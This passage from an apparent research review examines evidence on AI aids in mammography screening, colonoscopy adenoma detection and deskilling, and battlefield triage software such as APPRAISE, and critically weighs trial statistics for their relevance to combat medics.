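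Taib's readers were as experienced as anyone in these studies, and they handled false marks well but missed the unmarked cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, pointed out the same contrast. An expert can examine a falsely marked spot and dismiss it, but expertise helps with an unmarked cancer only if the reader keeps searching. This may explain why experience seems to protect better against commission errors than omission errors. The evidence for this difference is thin, because Taib's study included no beginners and none of these studies compared novices with experts on cancers that the software had missed.

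### Screening trials

So far, AI has not made breast cancer screening worse, despite the damage wrong advice can do. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently, or to screening with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. About 90% of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening.

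Extra detections alone can't rule out omission errors. Interval cancers, those found after a clear scan and before the next one is due, are a better check because they include the cancers that readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted them over two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a 12% lower rate that could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that AI reading would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. Their estimate ranged up to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly passed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

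Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but this may overstate the AI's benefit. According to the counts in The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, radiologists caught 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes.

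Other programs had similar results. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, one radiologist read each mammogram, which is closer to a medic's situation than the Swedish arrangement. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the share of women called back did not change significantly. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers as before. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers all three studies and advises against pooling them because they asked different questions. Among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, but the women were not randomly assigned.

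MASAI used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a larger test coming in England, a three-year program to include nearly 700,000 women.

### Why both kinds of study can be right

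The biggest difference is how often the software was wrong. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong on 30% of the second set, and Taib's software had missed 35% of the cancers, because the researchers picked cases to make errors common. For example, assume readers using the software find 11 more of every 100 cancers it marks and 32 fewer of every 100 it misses. The 32 is Taib's figure, and the 11 is hypothetical. If the software misses 35% of cancers, readers find about 4 fewer per 100 overall than they would without it. If it misses 10% and readers respond to it in the same way, they find almost 7 more, which is roughly MASAI's gain in sensitivity. On these numbers, the software helps readers find more cancers overall as long as it misses fewer than about a quarter of them.

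An average gain can therefore hide omission errors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that Transpara, the software used in MASAI, correctly classifies only about half of interval cancers. A radiologist without the software may have caught some of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group, but a trial that compares whole groups can't identify them.

Taib's readers worked alone in both rounds, whereas MASAI used the software's risk scores to drop the second radiologist for most women and keep one for those with the highest scores. The second reader therefore does little to catch a cancer that the software scores as low risk.

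However, cancer was much rarer in MASAI, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 had it, than in Taib's set, where two-thirds did. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who says that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Unmarked cancers may therefore be even easier to overlook in ordinary screening than in the experiment.

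Computer-aided detection (CADe), older software that marked suspected lesions on mammograms, spread widely in the United States, where insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* partly attributes this to how radiologists read alongside the software. The MASAI trial provides much better evidence for AI-assisted reading than CADe had when hospitals adopted it, but it covers two years of follow-up in one country.

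### What carries over to a medic

None of these readers was a medic, but like a medic on a first pass, they spent only seconds on each case. Taib's readers took between 25 and 34 seconds per case, depending on the number of marks. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, double-reading an exam took a mean of 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it. A medic, however, works amid noise and danger, with other people calling for help. These conditions probably make it more tempting to rely on an aid, although these studies don't test that.

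A more important difference favors the medic, who can examine the patient directly. A radiologist and the software work from the same image, so the radiologist has little independent evidence for catching its mistakes. A medic can feel a weak pulse, notice cold skin or hear confused answers, while a tablet connected to a finger sensor may detect none of these. This protects against mistakes only if the medic keeps examining people even when no alarm has sounded.

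Many screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram and send disagreements to a third reader or a meeting. A combat medic has no second reader. The closest equivalent in Tactical Combat Casualty Care is the slower second pass, but the same medic usually makes it with the same tablet. AI-STREAM suggests that a lone reader can benefit from an AI aid, but a woman whose cancer one radiologist misses will normally have another scan in a year or two. For a casualty with internal bleeding, the evacuation crew may be the first other people to check the medic's assessment, and by then it could be too late to save the casualty.

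Years of experience aren't directly comparable between radiologists and medics either. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in screening programs who read hundreds of mammograms a week. A radiologist with 13 months' experience could have read thousands, yet Dratsch's moderately experienced group was still misled almost as badly as the beginners. A medic with ten years' service may have sorted fewer than a hundred real casualties. For triage, that medic probably belongs with the inexperienced readers, so a wrong priority on the screen is as worrying as a missing alarm.

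The software for medics is also likely to be worse, because recordings of combat casualties are far scarcer than the more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries that MASAI's developers had. An aid that misses a third of serious bleeds would put medics in the same position as Taib's readers, for whom the help does more harm than good. Designers can lower the alarm threshold so that the aid misses fewer bleeds, and Taib's team recommends that makers of mammography software prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But they also warn against adding marks, because images with more of them took longer to read. A medic has less time to check false alarms, and each one the medic believes adds to overtriage.

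## AI-assisted colonoscopy and detection after the AI is switched off

The electrocardiogram and mammogram studies tested how people respond to an aid while it is running, so they can't show whether months of using one make a clinician worse without it. Three colonoscopy studies, from Poland, Japan and Norway, tried to measure that. The Polish study found a clear drop in unaided performance, and the other two found none.

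### How endoscopists search for adenomas

A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The endoscopist pushes it through the large bowel to the far end, the cecum, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back. The main targets are adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer. The endoscopist can usually remove an adenoma during the procedure, but some are easy to miss because they are flat, hidden behind a fold, or only a few millimeters across.

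The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the measure is crude, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones. It also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones.

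Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyzes the live colonoscopy video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. The endoscopist looks at the spot and decides whether it is a polyp. Many boxes are false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, most of them appearing briefly over bowel contents or irregularities in the lining.

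Computer-aided detection (CADe) raises the adenoma detection rate on average, from 36.7% to 44.7% in pooled results from 44 randomized trials reported by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. However, much of the gain comes from very small adenomas. In the randomized trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, endoscopists with CADe found more adenomas per patient than those without it, but about as many advanced adenomas, which are large or have cells that look closer to cancer. No randomized trial has yet found that CADe prevents bowel cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review.

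### Poland: a six-point drop on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that Sánchez graded as a signal. Four Polish endoscopy centers joined a randomized trial of CADe in bowel cancer screening and installed the software between November 25 and December 14, 2021. From then on, the equipment automatically turned the software on or off depending on the date of the examination, so endoscopists could not choose whether to use it. This also applied to patients who came for reasons other than screening, such as symptoms or a follow-up, and Budzyń and colleagues studied these patients.

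The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with those done on non-AI days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after installation to give people time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). On days when the same endoscopists used AI in the second period, their ADR was 25.3% (186 of 734).

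The result is harder to interpret because endoscopists did worse with AI than they had before it was introduced. They did slightly better on AI days than on non-AI days, though the 3-point gap could be chance. Across both kinds of day, ADR in the second period was 24.0%.

One explanation is that using AI lowered the endoscopists' unaided detection rate by six points and the software then restored half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect could have made CADe look better than it is in earlier randomized trials. If endoscopists used CADe on some patients and not on others, they may have performed worse than usual without it. Zhou thinks this argument is hard to support without checking how each trial was run.

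Some evidence suggests that skill loss explains at most part of the drop in detection after the AI is switched off. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, gave computer-aided detection (CADe) devices to randomly selected US veterans' hospitals. According to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose by 4 points at hospitals that adopted CADe and fell slightly at those that did not use it. Endoscopists at the comparison hospitals did not have the devices, so CADe can't have caused their decline.

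The other explanation for the Polish figures is that something else lowered detection in early 2022, both on days with AI and on days without it. Every center in the study used the software, so the data can't rule this out.

### What else changed in Poland

Patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). These changes probably had little effect on ADR. If the share of patients aged 60 or over fell from 55% to 49%, which would fit the published medians, that alone would lower ADR by about 1.2 points. The larger share of men would raise it by about half a point, because men have more adenomas.

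Unrecorded differences between patients are a bigger concern. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers gave the free slots to patients from the waiting list. The number of counted examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second (648 without AI and 734 with it). Patients who had waited for months may well have had less worrying symptoms than those seen promptly. The adjustment could not fully correct for this, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second.

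Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offered a simpler explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He suggested that the endoscopists had nearly twice as many patients and may have been rushed or tired. That is possible, but the patient counts don't establish it. They leave out screening examinations, which filled many of the slots before January, so total workload may have risen far less than the counts suggest. The first-period counts at the four centers were also oddly even, at 197, 198, 199 and 201. If the researchers took about 200 examinations from each center, the rise from 795 to 1,382 does not measure workload. However, they describe the sample as all eligible examinations.

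Withdrawal time would have helped to settle this, but the Polish records did not include it. Withdrawal time is how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the lining while pulling the colonoscope back, and hurried endoscopists find fewer adenomas.

The drop was also very uneven. The figures for the second period in this table come from subtracting the published first-period counts from the published totals:

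| Center | Unaided ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Centers 1 and 3, which started with the highest detection rates, account for about four-fifths of the shortfall. The five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could explain why the highest rates fell most. A center that records an unusually high rate over 200 examinations was probably a little lucky, so its rate will tend to be closer to average over the next 200. But regression to the mean doesn't explain why the average fell.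 Rates fell at all four centers, and only four endoscopists improved.

### Which adenomas went missing

Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI was introduced (0.063) as before (0.062). They found cancer in eight patients, compared with six in the larger group examined before. The missing adenomas were therefore not advanced, and were probably small. CADe is best at finding adenomas of this kind, which fits the idea that endoscopists had begun to leave that part of the search to the software. Any harm to patients was also smaller than a fall of a fifth in ADR suggests.

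Patients with at least one adenoma had an average of 1.91 in the first period and 1.92 in the second. If endoscopists had become less observant, they should also have missed some of the second and third adenomas in these patients, and the average should have fallen. The unchanged average fits better with fewer patients having adenomas in the second period. But the expected fall is only 0.1 or 0.2, which the study was too small to detect, so this is only weak evidence.

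The speed of the change is also surprising. The 734 AI-assisted examinations average about 39 for each of the 19 endoscopists. Some of the excluded early examinations and some screening work would add to that, but it is still very little exposure for people who had each done thousands of colonoscopies. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the endoscopists had only changed their habits.

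Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it, which is closer to a change of habit than a loss of ability. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance when CADe was on. But that experiment, like Taib's with mammograms, measured people with the software running, so it shows how omission errors might arise but not what happens on days when the software is off. An endoscopist who searches less without AI may still be able to search as well as ever, and may do so again once someone points out the lapse.

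### The letters about the Polish study

In a December 2025 letter about the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" describes the result better than deskilling. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practice that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals maintain the skills staff need when the software fails or misleads.

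The Polish study did not measure where endoscopists directed their attention, so van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they write that it shows reallocation already happening, though the idea is reasonable. Nothing the study did measure improved on non-AI days. If endoscopists had been exposing more of the bowel, they would probably have found more advanced adenomas, but they did not.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, raised the opposite worry in a letter, that the Polish study may have understated the effect. Its ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, flat, pale growths that can also become cancer and are harder to see than ordinary adenomas. They suspect that endoscopists who use AI wait for the box to appear instead of searching systematically, which would be most dangerous for lesions the software detects poorly. The Polish researchers agreed in their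 reply that the effect might be larger if these lesions were counted, but said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

### Japan: no decline over three years

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single center from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, so the same endoscopists worked in both. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Because patients were not assigned to rooms at random, the researchers used propensity score matching to pair patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 patients in each group.

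The researchers classed endoscopists with a pre-CADe ADR of 25% or above as high detectors and the rest as low detectors. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total over successive examinations. With a target of 25%, for example, each colonoscopy that detects an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level if the endoscopist's ADR is on target, rises if it is above and falls if it is below.

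In the rooms without CADe, the high detectors' curves climbed faster over time, while the low detectors' did not change significantly. Both groups did better with CADe. The high detectors' improvement is evidence against deskilling, because they had the most skill to lose and regression to the mean should also have pulled them down. But people who do colonoscopies for three years may improve anyway, which Pedersen's team in Norway calls a time effect. If everyone at a hospital would have improved by five points without AI but improved by only two with it, the results would look the same as these.

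*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, called the Japanese study "the first robust evidence" that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. It acknowledges that the study took place at one center, that the team included developers of the CADe system, and that no beginners took part. But it wrongly says that in Poland ADR fell after CADe was withdrawn, and fell most among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish centers never withdrew CADe, and every endoscopist there had done more than 2,000 procedures.

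### The dispute over larger lesions in Japan

Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the Japanese data, endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, more high-grade adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without CADe. The cancer rate in those rooms was more than double the rate in rooms with CADe. They suggest that CADe draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. If so, a rising adenoma detection rate (ADR) would no longer indicate good protection against cancer.

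Okumura argues in *Reply to Henry and East* that endoscopists would be unlikely to need software to see these lesions, because the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across and the high-grade adenomas 10.3 mm. He therefore attributes the difference to unrecorded differences between the patients in the two kinds of room. This is plausible, since small yellow boxes are unlikely to hide a two-centimeter tumor. But his explanation also casts doubt on the finding of no deskilling, which depends on the same matching. If matching failed to balance the patients' cancers, it may have failed to balance their adenomas too.

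Some of the percentages in the reply also don't match its counts. It reports high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers at 1.8% and 0.7%. But it counts 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas, and 31 and 16 cancers. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts come to 3.4% and 3.1%, and 1.3% and 0.7%. The printed percentages would make sense as shares of the lesions found, because CADe adds many small adenomas to the total, which lowers the share that is dangerous. If so, the groups barely differ in high-grade adenomas per patient. The difference in cancers remains, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, which is much weaker evidence than the P value of 0.001 that both sides quote.

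This dispute is about what endoscopists miss while CADe is on, so it is more relevant to omission errors than to deskilling. It also affects how reassuring stable detection rates are, because an endoscopist could keep a steady ADR while getting worse at finding clinically important lesions.

### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to testing what happens when an aid is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked in three phases, first unaided, then with CADe, then unaided again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies in the study between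 November 2021 and June 2025.

Pedersen and colleagues used a different outcome measure from the Polish study. They used PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses PDR-5 because it doesn't require waiting for the laboratory to examine the tissue. The endoscopist judges the polyp's size by eye, against the forceps or snare.

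| Group | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

CADe helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced endoscopists differed significantly from their starting level. The odds ratio between the first and last phases, unadjusted for differences between the patients, was 1.03 for the inexperienced group and 0.93 for the experienced group.

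The inexperienced group appears to have kept more than half its gain mostly because the three of its seven endoscopists who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four had a detection rate of 37.5% before CADe and 38.8% after it. The rate for those three fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but the later figure is 10 positive examinations out of 56, so the drop could easily be chance. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the last phase may have been too small to detect a modest lasting effect.

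These endoscopists were also still learning. An average of 17 months separated their first-phase and last-phase examinations, enough time to improve through ordinary practice. An unchanged rate could mean that their skill stayed the same, or that they improved and then lost the gain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied a separate question in six endoscopists, whether people who train with CADe from the start learn less.

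The experienced group provides the better test of deskilling because its samples were large and its members were no longer learning quickly. Its odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so both results could reflect a modest true loss.

### Why the studies may disagree

The choice of outcome could explain much of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. In the Polish study, detection of ordinary adenomas fell while detection of advanced ones held steady. The Norwegian trial used PDR-5, which excludes anything smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed the effect if using CADe makes people worse only at spotting 3 mm growths. PDR-5 does include serrated lesions, which Levartovsky and Kopylov were worried about, and it did not fall.

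The studies also differed in when they tested people. The Polish endoscopists worked unaided on some days and used AI on others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues think that the effect is stronger while people are still using the software and may fade after they stop. Their study design could hide a short dip in detection. In the experienced group, examinations in the last phase took place on average about four months after those in the CADe phase, so a bad first week would barely change the overall result.

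This difference matters a great deal for medics. A medic whose tablet fails during a mass-casualty event is in the position of a Polish endoscopist on a non-AI day, but doesn't have months to readjust. Even a two-week dip in performance, which would be a minor problem for a hospital, would be serious for that medic's casualties.

The only drop in detection came after the shortest exposure to AI. If skill erodes through lack of practice, three years of exposure should do more damage than three months, and the experienced Norwegians, who averaged 181 colonoscopies each with CADe, should have lost more than the Poles. The pattern favors either a change in habits, which can happen quickly, or something unrelated to AI in Poland in the winter of 2021–22.

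Perhaps the experienced Norwegians lost nothing because they never relied on CADe, which did not change what they found. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those late in their careers trusted CADe least, and most of them stopped using it by choice. Early-career endoscopists relied on it more. If that holds elsewhere, it weakens the Polish result, because the Polish endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience and should have been among the least likely to depend on the software. But 13 interviews are limited evidence, and the Polish equipment turned on automatically whether or not the endoscopist trusted it.

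The Polish study gives some reason to think that soon after experienced clinicians start using an aid, they search less carefully without it. It does not prove a loss of skill. Nobody has found a lasting loss in experienced endoscopists, but the evidence against one comes from a single Japanese center and six Norwegians, and neither study was well suited to detecting a small decline in finding small adenomas. None of the three studies included medics.

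### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists work under both conditions in random order. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, endoscopists who start with it will carry that loss into their unaided period, making the two conditions harder to compare. Randomizing endoscopists, or whole centers, to use CADe or go without it for a year or more would give a clearer comparison. Everyone would first work unaided for a few months, and both groups would then have regular unaided periods on the same dates. The group without CADe would show any change due to season, workload, patients or ordinary learning, which no group in the three studies could do. The AI group should also give up CADe entirely at the end, and the researchers should analyze the first days after that separately from the later months.

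Researchers would need to assign patients to days or rooms at random. They should record withdrawal time, count adenomas by size, and list advanced and serrated lesions separately. A reviewer who doesn't know each endoscopist's group should review the video recordings, because an endoscopist who knows the study is about deskilling may try harder on unaided days.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Polish study. It would compare the change in unaided ADR in one group with the change in the other, which involves four rates, and each adds its own random error. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of unaided colonoscopies needed for each rate is roughly

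n = 7.84 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four rates) / d²

If the detection rate is 28.4% in three groups and 22.4% in the fourth, detecting that 6-point drop takes about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies in each group, or 6,800 in all. Budzyń and colleagues had 1,443. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many as the 6,800. Both figures are minimums, because some endoscopists will change more than others. Leaving half the endoscopists without CADe would be easy to justify while its effect on cancer is unknown. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline makes no recommendation on using it.

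A similar trial with medics could be smaller and could avoid the main weakness of the Polish study, differences between patients. Every medic can sort the same set of simulated casualties, each with a priority that experts have agreed in advance.

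## Triage software for combat medics

US and British military researchers are working on several triage aids, most of them still prototypes. The furthest along is APPRAISE, a US Army app that estimates whether a casualty is bleeding dangerously. Other projects send robots to find and assess the wounded, predict who will need blood or surgery, or test whether soldiers would let an AI system make triage decisions for them.

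### APPRAISE: bleeding risk from heart rate and blood pressure

More than 90% of service members who die from uncontrolled bleeding die before reaching a medical facility, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage*. When the bleeding is inside the chest or abdomen, the medic has to suspect it before sending the casualty to a surgeon.

APPRAISE runs on an Android phone or tablet and receives heart rate and blood pressure from a patient monitor over Bluetooth. It discards unreliable readings, combines the rest in a linear regression model (a weighted sum of the measurements) and shows a new risk level every minute, either I (low), II (average) or III (high). The model does not include the wounds, the cause of injury or how the casualty looks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics,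 lists only one compatible monitor. A medic with a dozen casualties and one monitor would have to move it from person to person.

The FDA cleared APPRAISE on April 5, 2024, as a Class II device, the middle of its three risk classes. The Army had to show that the app was substantially equivalent to a program already on the market that detects unstable circulation, but not that medics save more lives with it. Clearance lets the Army's medical research command license the app for military use, according to the U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*. The FDA allows medics to use it to separate casualties who need urgent evacuation from those who may not be at risk of hemorrhage, but describes it as "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a medic who evacuates every Level III casualty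 first is letting the app direct much of the response.

To validate the app, the Army ran it on the recorded vital signs of 5,895 trauma patients from eight transport sites and one emergency department. Trauma registries, which record injuries and transfusions, showed which patients had been bleeding. The table gives each patient's first reading, with percentages worked out from the published counts:

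| Risk level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Share at this level who were bleeding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 (4.6%) | 1,347 (25.2%) | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| II (average) | 257 (47.3%) | 3,631 (67.8%) | 6.6% | 0.70 |
| III (high) | 261 (48.1%) | 374 (7.0%) | 41.1% | 6.88 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of bleeding patients who get a given level divided by the share of other patients who get it. Multiplying the odds of bleeding before the reading by this ratio gives the odds after it. *VALIDATION OF THE FIELD AI TRIAGE ALGORITHM IN SPECIAL OPERATIONS SURGICAL TEAMS* (Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19% of casualties in 37 combat mass-casualty events received a transfusion. If a similar share, 20 casualties in 100, are bleeding, the odds before the reading are 1 to 4. A Level III reading raises them to 1.72 to 1, a 63% chance of bleeding,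 and a Level I reading lowers the chance to about 4%. APPRAISE would put about 10 of the 20 bleeding casualties at Level III, 9 at Level II and 1 at Level I. It would also put about 6 of the other 80 at Level III.

The main problem is at Level II, where nearly half of the bleeding patients started. A medic who takes "average" to mean "fine" would miss them. The figures also include patients with obvious wounds, whom a medic would have recognized without software. APPRAISE could perform quite differently on hidden bleeding, which is where a medic needs the help.

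The app did better on these patients than on the smaller group used to develop it. For that smaller group, *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) reported likelihood ratios of 0.28, 1.00 and 5.75 for the three levels, based on 198 bleeding patients. The improvement is encouraging because performance usually falls on new patients. An independent statistician did the later analysis on blinded data, according to the Defense Health Agency's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025).

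But the patients were unlike combat casualties. According to the FDA summary, performance was consistent across age groups, sites and types of injury, except that a high reading was less reliable for penetrating injuries, mainly because there were so few. Among the 391 casualties in Lagazzi's combat records, 50% had blast injuries, 37% had penetrating ones and fewer than 3% had purely blunt ones. The evidence for APPRAISE is therefore weakest for the injuries combat medics see most.

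In a usability study, Army medics found the app easy to use and interpreted its output correctly. The study did not show what they would do when the app's level contradicts what they see. The break-even formula from the electrocardiogram studies also cannot be applied, because the validation did not measure how well medics identify the same bleeding patients with and without the app.

### What goes into an aid and what stays with the medic

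Field AI Triage, a prototype from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, uses more information than APPRAISE. The medic describes the casualty aloud, for example as having a gunshot wound to the lower chest, and speech recognition and a language model turn the description into data. A prediction model combines this data with vital signs to estimate whether the casualty will need a transfusion or surgery. The medic still has to look at the wounds and describe them, so the design preserves some practice that a purely sensor-based aid would remove.

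Lagazzi and colleagues tested only the prediction model, using records of patients whom special operations surgical teams had treated in 2017 and 2019. They repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, and concluded that it can predict transfusions and operations from information available in the field. Field AI Triage had earlier predicted massive transfusions among patients in civilian and military trauma registries. But the researchers fitted and tested this version on the same teams' patients, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on other teams' patients. The records also show what surgeons did, which may not be what the patients needed. Surgeons in the field sometimes open an abdomen only to check for bleeding, and Lagazzi's team acknowledges that this may distort the results. They next plan to test the system on live patients in ambulances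 and hospitals.

In *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, Williams, Caldwell and colleagues asked 12 triage specialists which measurements a triage aid should use. They ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers repeated rounds of questions and discusses the answers in between. Nine of the specialists were physicians, two were nurses and only one was a medic, paramedic or corpsman (the Navy's equivalent of a medic), so the people who would use the aid were barely represented. Four had never done triage in a mass-casualty event.

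Support was highest for heart rate and blood oxygen, at 91% each. It was 73% for how long a tourniquet had been on, and 64% each for blood pressure and breathing rate. The panel agreed that some checks should stay manual, including "shake and shout", in which the medic shakes a casualty and shouts to see whether he responds. This is sensible because the medic can tell from this one check whether the casualty can hear, understand and move.

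Only 27% of the panel wanted the aid to use compensatory reserve, an estimate of how much more blood a casualty can lose before the body can no longer compensate. The estimate comes from the shape of the pulse wave. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, it detects failing circulation earlier than vital signs do, but such systems still need prospective validation. Heart rate and blood oxygen, which the panel preferred, can both look normal while a casualty is bleeding internally.

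### Drones and robot dogs in the DARPA Triage Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended its three-year Triage Challenge in November 2026. One part was for algorithms that detect signs in physiological data that a patient will need a lifesaving procedure, and the other was for teams whose drones and robots find and assess casualties. In the 2025 round, DARPA gave these teams points for each injury they identified correctly and deducted points for wrong reports, which discouraged guessing.

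RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million top prize in the final (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Its drones search open ground while three robot dogs go into buildings and look under vehicles. One camera on each dog estimates heart rate from tiny changes in the color of a casualty's face, and another measures breathing from chest movement. Medics see the results as colored pins on a tablet map.

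The best evidence on medics comes from the part of the final where they worked alongside the robots in simulations with actors and manikins. Medics working with RoboScout found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica report. The team also detected three casualties who seemed stable at first but got worse because of internal bleeding.

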